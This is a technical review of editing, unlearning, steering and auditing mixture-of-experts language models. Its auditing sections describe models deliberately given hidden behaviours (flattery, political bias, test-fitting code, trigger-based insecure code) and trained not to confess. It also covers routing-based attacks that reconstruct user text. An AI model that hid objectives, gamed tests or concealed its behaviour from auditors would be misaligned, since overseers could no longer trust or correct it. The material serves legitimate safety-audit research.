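Unlearning means training a finished model to lose some of its knowledge and keep the rest. Most methods raise the loss on a forget set, which contains the unwanted knowledge, and hold it down on a retain set of other text:

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

A common test of whether hazardous knowledge has been removed is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. Ideally, the model's WMDP score falls to 25 percent, the level of guessing, while its score on a general exam such as MMLU stays the same.

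In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied four unlearning methods to two MoE models, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and two dense models, LLaMA3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The MoE models generally lost far more of the knowledge they were meant to keep. Gradient ascent, which only raises the loss on the forget set, lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's WMDP score from 41.9 to 29.5 percent, but also lowered its MMLU score from 59.8 to 33.9 percent.

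The cause was a change in routing. As training continued, the router sent the forget set to fewer and fewer of its original experts. The experts that replaced them had little to do with the subject, but training changed them anyway and damaged their other functions. The original experts ran less often, so they received less training. The loss on the forget set rose as intended, but much of the knowledge may have stayed in the original experts.

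Freezing the routers didn't solve the problem. A router's choice depends on its input, which changes when training alters the experts in earlier layers. With the routers frozen, Qwen1.5-MoE's MMLU score still fell to 32.4 percent.

SEUF, a method from Zhuang and colleagues, trains only one expert and its router, changing 0.06 percent of the model's parameters. It picks the expert with the highest average routing weight on the forget set and adds a loss that keeps the router selecting that expert. When SEUF was combined with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts the model's internal activations on unwanted text, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 53.5 percent on MMLU, compared with 35.6 percent for RMU alone. Its WMDP score was about 25 percent with the combination and 26 percent with RMU alone.

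The study's control experiments suggest that this result does not show that the chosen expert held the knowledge. The choice of expert mattered on Qwen1.5-MoE, where training a random expert left the WMDP score at 35.1 percent. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, however, training a random expert lowered the score to 27.2 percent, slightly below the 28.6 percent reached with the chosen expert. In another test on the same model, an expert with less than half the top expert's routing weight gave almost the same result, although experts with still lower weights did much more damage. Disrupting one expert's output affects every later layer, so it can suppress an answer even if the knowledge is elsewhere.

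Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, let all the experts change and restricted the routers instead. For an update $u$ to expert $j$'s row of the router's matrix, they require

$$u \cdot x = 0 \ \text{ if } x \text{ used expert } j, \qquad u \cdot x \le \tau \ \text{ if it did not}$$

for inputs $x$ from the retain set. Here $\tau$ is the gap between expert $j$'s score and the lowest score among the selected experts. If the expert is 0.3 short of selection on some input, the update may raise its score there by up to 0.3, minus a small safety margin. The retained text then keeps its experts, while the rest of the router's matrix can still change. Checking every retained input at every step would take too much computation, so GRIP enforces the rule approximately on each training batch. A cheaper version corrects the routers once, after the unlearning.

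With RMU on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, GRIP raised the similarity between the expert sets used before and after unlearning from 0.43 to 0.96. Accuracy on retained knowledge rose from 35 to 65 percent, and accuracy on the forget questions was 24 percent, but training took 1.71 times as long. The faster version took 1.21 times as long and had 66 percent accuracy on retained knowledge and 28 percent on the forget questions. The dense comparison model had 70 percent accuracy on retained knowledge, but that figure comes from earlier papers about other models, so the remaining gap may be unrelated to routing.

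Zhu and colleagues also found that supposedly removed knowledge can remain in experts that the router has stopped using, and that GRIP left less of it behind. When they changed the form of the test questions, accuracy on the forget set rose by an average of 4.5 points with GRIP, 11.5 points with ordinary unlearning of the same MoE model, and 2.5 points in a dense model.

Another problem is that the retain set may hardly reach the experts that need protection. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, showed this by splitting the gradient that reaches an expert into two parts:

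$$\nabla L = -p_f\, \bar{g}_f + \lambda\, p_r\, \bar{g}_r$$

Here $p_f$ and $p_r$ are the shares of forget and retain tokens that use the expert, and $\bar{g}_f$ and $\bar{g}_r$ are the average gradients from those tokens. Suppose an expert runs on 40 percent of the forget tokens but only 2 percent of the retain tokens. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the average gradients are equally large, the push to forget is 20 times as strong as the push to preserve. Setting $\lambda$ to 20 would correct the imbalance for this expert, but an expert that runs equally often on both sets would then forget very little.

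Their method, TRACE, gives extra weight to retain tokens that use the neglected experts. It trains only experts that run unusually often on the forget set. By a standard rule for outliers, these are experts whose frequency is above the upper quartile by at least 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles. The table compares TRACE with other methods. ESFT, originally a fine-tuning method, trains the top experts in each layer.

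| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 53.9% | 59.5% | 49.0% | 56.7% |
| Training all parameters | 25.6% | 23.0% | 31.3% | 37.2% |
| SEUF | 26.1% | 49.2% | 28.3% | 45.5% |
| ESFT | 28.3% | 53.2% | 24.9% | 51.0% |
| TRACE, choice of experts only | 26.6% | 57.3% | 24.9% | 53.4% |
| TRACE | 27.1% | 58.2% | 26.4% | 55.4% |

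Choosing the right experts accounts for most of TRACE's advantage over training all parameters. The extra weighting added only one or two points here. It mattered more when Xie and colleagues removed knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model scored 55.2 on retained facts without the weighting and 66.0 with it. It had scored 62.5 before unlearning, so it also learned some of the retain set, which came from a fan encyclopedia. The weighting lengthened training by 5 percent.

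These results seem to contradict Zhuang and colleagues, who found that training one expert worked better than training several. But they made that comparison with gradient ascent, which normally has no retain set to protect the additional experts. TRACE also uses several experts because knowledge of the forget set is spread out, which is consistent with the finding that excluding single experts had little effect on the recall of capitals.

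With these precautions, researchers can remove knowledge from MoE models, and the damage to other knowledge looks similar to that in dense models. No study found that routing made unlearning easier than in a comparable dense model, and methods designed for dense models did considerably worse when applied unchanged to MoE models. The routing record helps an editor choose which experts to train, but the router can send text away from those experts during training, so the editor has to monitor it.

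### Keeping some experts and discarding the rest

If the experts for a subject formed a separate group, an editor could switch off or update that group without changing the rest. *EMO*, by Wang, Bhagia and Min, describes an MoE model trained to form such groups. Each layer has 128 experts, one of which is shared and always runs. The model has 14 billion parameters, uses 1 billion on each token, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens.

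The tokens of one document usually belong to the same subject, so the researchers made them share a pool of experts. The router first computes its probabilities $p_t$ for each of the document's $T$ tokens. The pool $D$ contains the $d$ experts with the highest average:

$$D = \text{the } d \text{ experts with the highest values of } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

The router then selects each token's experts only from the pool. Suppose a layer has four experts, runs one per token, and has a pool of two. If the average probabilities over a document are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the pool consists of experts 1 and 2. A token with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 would normally go to expert 3, but in this document it goes to expert 2.

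Training uses no subject labels, only the boundaries between documents, and different documents can have different pools. Training draws a new pool size for each document, from 8 to all 127 routed experts, because a model trained with a single pool size worked poorly with any other. Load balancing has to cover many documents, because balancing within small batches conflicted with the pools and made training unstable.

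With all its experts, EMO performed about as well as a standard MoE model with the same architecture and training text. It scored slightly higher on MMLU (42.8 against 42.4 percent) and slightly lower on the other four sets of tests. The largest gap was 1.9 points, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

The researchers then picked a subject, ranked the experts in each layer by their average routing probability on a few examples, and discarded all but the highest-ranked. The table gives accuracy without further training. The MMLU figures are averages over 16 subjects, each with its own set of experts.

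| Experts kept per layer | Standard MoE, MMLU | EMO, MMLU | Standard MoE, GSM8K | EMO, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.4% | 42.8% | 13.9% | 12.0% |
| 64 | 39.4% | 42.5% | 4.9% | 11.0% |
| 32 | 30.8% | 41.4% | 2.4% | 11.7% |
| 16 | 24.6% | 39.9% | 2.3% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 36.1% | 2.9% | 6.9% |

*EMO* reports that its model lost about 1 percentage point across all the tests when it kept 25 percent of its experts, and about 3 points when it kept 12.5 percent. The standard model lost roughly 10 and 15 points. On MMLU, the standard model with 16 experts did no better than guessing, while EMO kept about five sixths of its margin over guessing. Fine-tuning the reduced models didn't close the gap. EMO's accuracy also fell quickly to the level of guessing when the experts were chosen at random, so the ranking does find experts that matter for the subject.

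The researchers also grouped tokens by their routing. The standard model's groups had labels such as "prepositions" and "definite articles", while EMO's groups matched subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics. In a health article, nearly all the tokens fell into EMO's health group. An investigator would therefore learn more about a text's subject from EMO's routing record than from the standard model's.

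These experiments show that a small group of experts, together with attention and the shared expert, is enough for a subject. But 16 experts can be sufficient even if another 30 contain half of the model's knowledge of the subject. Someone who wanted to remove a dangerous ability would therefore need the reverse test, which removes the group and measures what remains of the subject and of everything else. *EMO* only proposes removing experts in this way, for example excluding those for gambling or adult content from an application for children.

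In a limited test of editing, the researchers took 32 experts out of the model, fine-tuned them separately, and put them back. The complete model improved, though less than the 32 experts had on their own. This is promising for updating one subject at a time, but the smaller improvement suggests that the groups still depend on which other experts can run.

EMO's advantage came from its training rather than from a better way of choosing experts. A more elaborate selection method helped the standard model when many experts remained but couldn't prevent its decline. Further training an existing standard model with document pools produced some of the same structure, but less than training with them from the start.

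### Choosing in advance where knowledge goes

Developers can also decide before training which parameters should learn from which text. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method that works in dense models, because it acts on the gradients of training and needs no router. It multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. For a vector of activations $h$ and a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, the model computes

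$$h' = m \odot h + (1 - m) \odot \text{stop}(h)$$

The stop operation leaves a value unchanged but blocks its gradient. The two terms always add up to $h$, so the model's predictions stay the same and only its learning changes. If the mask is 1 for the first 50 neurons when a text is labelled "chemistry", only the incoming weights of those neurons learn from chemistry in that layer. A developer could later delete the 50 neurons to remove what they learned.

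Gradient routing is the most direct way to make one part of a model solely responsible for something, since the developer controls what the other parts learn from. EMO limits which experts run and leaves the choice of groups to training, while gradient routing limits which weights change and requires someone to label the data. The labels are a weakness because the rest of the model would still learn from chemistry texts that lack the label. It would also learn from labelled texts through any weights that the mask doesn't cover. The developer also has to know what to confine before training starts, so the method can't help with a company name that nobody suspected of triggering insecure code.

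### Steering a model while it runs

Steering changes what a model does without changing its weights. In a dense model, researchers usually add a vector $v$ to the residual stream at one layer. *One Model, Many Minds* (2026) gives this version:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\, v$$

To find $v$, researchers run the same questions with and without an instruction, such as to answer as a teacher, and take the difference between the average activations. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added vector. If $h$ has length 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the added vector has length 10.

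*ExpertSteer* (2025) steers a model with a vector taken from a different model that knows more about a subject (the "expert" of the title), and reports better results than earlier steering methods for three models on 15 benchmarks. A vector can therefore steer a model without corresponding to anything the model uses by itself. Steering single neurons, as Arora and colleagues did with the "say a capital" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, gives more specific information about where a behaviour is located.

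In an MoE model, researchers can instead raise or lower the router's scores for chosen experts. A 2025 method by Fayyaz and colleagues switches experts on or off. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes a more gradual version for mathematics problems in different languages. Without steering, the model solved 92.8 percent of the problems in Spanish but only 52.8 percent in Swahili. When the model worked on problems in languages other than English and Chinese, its dominant languages, the researchers raised the scores of middle-layer experts associated with one of those two. The increase was larger for experts with a stronger association with the dominant language and a higher original score.

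The effects of such steering are hard to interpret because a layer runs a fixed number of experts. Bringing one in pushes another out, and either can change the model's behaviour. To separate the two effects, an investigator would have to replace the same expert with different ones and compare the results. Steering towards an expert also activates whatever else that expert does, whereas a steering vector can in principle change a single feature. Ternovtsii and Bilak's single-neuron experts reduce this problem. Researchers have also reported that some safety behaviour in MoE models depends on relatively few experts.

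Adding a steering vector to an MoE model, like editing it, alters the input to later routers and can change which experts run. The model's behaviour then changes because of both the vector itself and the different experts, a problem that dense models don't have because they have no routers. *RARE* (2026) presents a method for separating steering from routing. An investigator can also record which experts run with and without the vector, or hold the original selection fixed while adding it.

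## Auditing a whole model in practice

An editor starts with a known behaviour, but an auditor has to find out whether the model does anything that needs changing, such as writing insecure code when the text includes a particular company's name. The auditor can go through the model's parts one by one, or run the model on a lot of text and look for anything odd. Routing could help with both methods, since an auditor can list the experts and record which ones the router chooses.

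### How many parts there are to read

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, or 6,144 experts to label. Each expert has 768 neurons, for a total of 4.7 million. Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model about a quarter of the size, has 458,752 neurons. Learned features are even more numerous. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives 262,144 features as typical for a transcoder, the trained replacement for one feed-forward layer, in a model of about this size. Over 48 layers, that comes to 12.6 million features. At one minute per label, a person could read all the expert labels in about 100 hours. Reading without a break, they would need nine years for the neuron labels and 24 years for the feature labels.

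The list of experts is short because each expert does a lot. On gpt-oss-20b, even the feature-based descriptions in *RouterInterp* scored only 0.49 out of 1 for predicting when an expert runs. A label also can't cover anything that was absent from the text used to write it. If the company's name occurs on average once in ten million tokens, a sample of 2 million tokens has an 82 percent chance of not containing it. If the behaviour depends on experts running together, the auditor has 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight to consider in each layer.

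### Looking for unusual routing

An auditor can also search the routing record, without labels, for inputs that produce unusual scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled and reversed the tokens of 16 web texts and measured the router's confidence, the highest probability it gave to any expert. Confidence was lower on the scrambled texts than on the originals.

Their explanation is that training aligns the router's matrix with the main directions in which ordinary text varies. Scrambled text produces vectors that align less with them, so the experts' scores are closer together. For example, with four experts and scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the highest probability is 0.71. Halving the scores lowers it to 0.48.

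This is a weak test for an audit because it didn't include any hidden triggers. Anyone can see that a text is scrambled, but a prompt that mentions a company is ordinary text, so there is little reason to expect it to lower the router's confidence.

With labelled examples, an auditor can use the record for a more specific search. In *RouteScan*, Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to detect harmful requests from the number of a prompt's tokens that went to each expert. They estimated these counts from the number of GPU threads working for each expert, so the auditor never saw the prompt. They trained a linear classifier on harmful prompts and on harmless copies with the offending words replaced, then tested it on a collection of prompts left out of training.

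The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The classifier's AUROC was above 0.91 for all four MoE models, and at least 0.95 for harmful prompts disguised with tricks that were not in the training data. But AUROC measures how well the classifier ranks prompts, not how accurate it is at a particular threshold. In the hardest test with disguised prompts, it was right on only 85 percent of prompts at its preset threshold.

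Rare events make this worse. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a classifier flags 90 percent of harmful requests and 10 percent of harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The method also needs examples of what it is meant to detect. And it classifies the user's request instead of the model's behaviour, so it would probably miss insecure code written in response to a harmless request.

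Watching a few selected experts may not be enough. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) examined router scores in Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, two models that process images and text. In both models, the scores associated with refusing a request varied across many layers and experts.

### Routing records as a privacy risk

Routing records can expose what users wrote. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a transformer to reconstruct text from the list of experts that gpt-oss-20b selected. After training on 100 million tokens, it correctly recovered 91.2 percent of the tokens in new 32-token sequences. A simpler network that processed each token separately recovered 63.1 percent.

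The record has ample room for this information. The model runs 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, so the choices for one token can carry at most

$$24 \log_2 \binom{32}{4} \approx 363 \text{ bits}$$

The layer entropies that Nuriyev and Kulp measured add up to 206 bits. The true total is lower because the layers carry some of the same information. For comparison, picking one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes less than 18 bits.

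Nuriyev and Kulp conclude that companies should protect routing records as carefully as the text itself. Their attack assumes the attacker can see the routing in every layer and can collect matching text and routing from the same family of models. They did not systematically test long texts.

Keeping only totals for each request gives better protection. When Lv and colleagues tried to reconstruct synthetic medical prompts from their own data, the results had little in common with the originals and contained none of the exact names, dates or other sensitive details. A classifier could still tell to some extent whether a prompt concerned cancer, with an AUROC of about 0.73. But totals don't show which word an expert ran on, so they are less useful for tracing a behaviour.

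The training data can leak too. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to determine whether a given text had been used to fine-tune a model. For OLMoE fine-tuned on scientific papers, an attack that used only the model's outputs identified 86.9 percent of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. Adding each expert's average routing probability raised this to 95.3 percent. Across three models and three kinds of text, the gain ranged from 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points.

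Freezing the router during fine-tuning didn't prevent the leak, because fine-tuning also changes the router's input vectors. An auditor could use the same test to check whether a developer had fine-tuned a model on a suspicious document. They would need the document, the model from before fine-tuning, and enough similar text to fine-tune copies for comparison.

### What the routing record leaves out

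A routing record contains nothing about attention, and it is uninformative about shared experts, which run on every token.

Much of a mixture-of-experts model's output may depend on its shared experts. Shabalin and Piotrowski drew attribution graphs of the neurons in Gemma 4 26B-A4B for 23 short prompts. Each layer of the model has one shared expert and 128 routed ones, of which eight run for each token. In most layers, the routed experts together had no more than about half of the influence. After the researchers removed the less influential parts of the graphs, no neurons from routed experts remained in the last five layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski caution that the graphs may measure influence poorly, so routed experts could matter more than these results suggest.

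The influence that routed experts did have came mostly from one or two per layer, so an auditor who read the labels of all eight selected experts would spend most of the time on experts that contributed little. The Gini index, which measures inequality from 0 when all shares are equal to nearly 1 when one expert has everything, averaged 0.92 across the experts in a layer. It would have been 0.62 if the eight experts running on each token had contributed equally.

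The record also omits everything that happens inside an expert. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* followed three model families through training and found that the importance ranking of experts stayed fairly stable between pre-training checkpoints, while that of neurons kept changing. An auditor who compared two versions of a model only by their experts could miss changes in the neurons.

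Ranking all the neurons may not reveal a planted behaviour. The order of the neurons hardly changed during post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a model into an assistant, with median rank correlations of at least 0.997 between checkpoints. But the correlation can be that high even if a few neurons out of millions change a lot, and those few might be enough to produce the behaviour.

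The same paper gives a reason to vary the format of the test questions. The neurons most important for a subject in multiple-choice questions overlapped by an average of 35 percent with those most important when the model wrote out its answers on the same subject, compared with 61 to 67 percent for two samples in the same format. An audit that used only multiple-choice questions would leave many of the neurons used for written answers untested.

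### A blind audit of dense models

Researchers have tested auditing tools by hiding a behaviour in a model and asking someone else to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams of human auditors found a hidden objective. Such exercises are hard to repeat because the auditors know the answer afterwards. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced human auditors with an AI investigator so that they could compare many tools.

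Researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool got 16 runs.

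One of the behaviours was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In a model that had learned it from documents, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE tool ran the model on 50 general questions and listed the 50 strongest features at each token in layer 50. A language model then discarded the tokens whose features had no common theme. Some of the remaining features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the model's bias became clear.

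The features provided a lead before anyone had named the behaviour, which is close to what an auditor needs. But an even simpler tool, which needed no access to the model's internals, found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. It made the model begin its answers with chosen words, using many prompts written by another language model.

Over all 56 models, chatting alone succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which had the model continue raw text without the chat format, reached 58.0 percent. SAEs gave little benefit overall. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on chatting alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

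Part of the problem was that the investigator did not always follow up on the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing answers that fitted only the test cases. The SAE revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that more capable investigators may make better use of such tools.

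Attribution graphs have been more useful when researchers already know what to look for. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied signs of distress in Gemma 3 27B, another dense model, after users repeatedly rejected its answers to impossible puzzles. They traced which neurons were involved and used a language model to select 41 that seemed related to distress or apology. Multiplying these neurons' output weights by −4 reduced the share of conversations with clear distress from 66 to 31 percent, while scores on two general tests did not change. The researchers knew in advance to look for distress, which an auditor would not have been told.

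### Adapting the tools to MoE models

An SAE can work on an MoE model without a new design, because MoE models have a residual stream just as dense models do. Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* page offers SAEs that Andy Arditi released in September 2025 for the residual stream at some of the model's layers. Each SAE has about 131,000 features. *RouterInterp* shows that researchers can also connect such features to the router's choices. But a residual-stream feature may combine the output of several experts and attention heads, so finding the feature doesn't show which part of the model produced it.

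Size is a larger obstacle. The interpretability company Goodfire trained two SAEs, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics, on DeepSeek-R1, an MoE model with 671 billion parameters. Goodfire reports in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* that steering R1 required some new methods. Few outsiders can run a model this large, so the release page, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, also provides a database of the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

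*Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how Goodfire's engineers had to modify an inference server to collect 3 billion activation vectors overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters.

Transcoders are harder to adapt because they have to imitate all the experts in a layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one on a layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 256 routed experts and one shared expert. Each expert has 512 neurons, so the layer has 131,584. Only 25.6 percent of these neurons had a closely matching feature in the transcoder. This rose to 44.0 percent when they started its training from the neurons' own weights. They doubt that a transcoder is worth training unless it has far more features than the layer has neurons.

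Whether neurons are good enough depends on how specific the behaviour is. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, and checked whether the text that most strongly activated the best unit for each phrase contained that phrase. It did for 75.6 percent of phrases with transcoder features, 20.1 percent with the neurons of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an MoE model, and almost none with the neurons of dense models. An auditor might therefore find a neuron for a company's name in an MoE model, but a transcoder would be more likely to have a unit for it.

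Circuits are also hard to trace through a router. Most tracing methods use gradients to predict the effect of a small change, but a small change can make the router switch experts. Suppose a layer runs only the expert with the highest router score. Expert 1 has a router score of 1.00 and adds 0.3 to the score of an answer, while expert 2 has a router score of 0.98 and would subtract 0.5. If a change in an earlier layer lowers expert 1's router score by 0.03, expert 2 runs instead and the answer's score drops by 0.8. The gradient doesn't capture this drop because it is calculated while expert 1 is running.

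Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, correct for such switches. They replaced experts in up to three layers and predicted how the model's preference between two answers would change:

$$\widehat{\Delta} = \Delta_{\text{smooth}} + S_{\text{free}} - S_{\text{fixed}}$$

The first term is the usual prediction from gradients and second derivatives. The other two terms come from a simplified copy of the model's response, computed once with later routers free to switch experts and once with the original experts held fixed. The difference between those two terms estimates what switching experts adds.

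On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, this reduced prediction error by 60 percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 47 percent for Gemma 4 26B-A4B. It also changed which experts looked important. On the Qwen model, the method found 79 percent of the five most influential combinations of replacements, compared with 63 percent for the best gradient method.

To check that switching was the cause, Xu and colleagues ran the real models with the choice of later experts held fixed. The gradient method's error fell by about 99 percent, while the replacements kept over 90 percent of their average effect. An investigator could therefore fix the choice of experts and trace the rest accurately, but the circuit would omit any effect that works by changing the route. The correction avoids this limitation, but it currently takes more computation than making each replacement and running the model.

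### What a fair comparison would need

No published study appears to have run the same blind audit on matched MoE and dense models. AuditBench's main models and its second set, based on Qwen3 14B, are all dense. *RouteScan* tests MoE models, but for harmful requests rather than hidden behaviours.

Such a study would need models trained on the same text with the same recipe. One dense model should match the MoE model's active parameters and another its total parameters, because which design looks better can depend on which count is matched. Researchers would then plant the same behaviours in each model and check that they were equally strong and that the models' answers rarely revealed them, at similar rates. Some behaviours should depend on rare triggers, such as a company's name, because labels based on ordinary text are likely to miss them.

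The way researchers plant the behaviours could also favour one design. If they fine-tuned only the attention layers, the routing record might show little, while fine-tuning the experts or the router could make it unusually informative. The study should therefore use several training methods.

It should also include models with nothing planted in them. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator had ten guesses, so the results don't show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none. A method that raised many false alarms would be little use on a real model.

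All investigators would need the same budget and the same chat tools. The MoE team would add routing records and expert labels. The dense team would get labels for groups of neurons of similar size, so that the comparison tested the experts themselves and not just the benefit of a shorter list. Both teams should also try SAEs. Distinguishing a 50 percent success rate from a 40 percent one would take roughly 390 independent runs for each design. Repeated runs on one model are not fully independent, so the study would need many planted behaviours as well as many runs.
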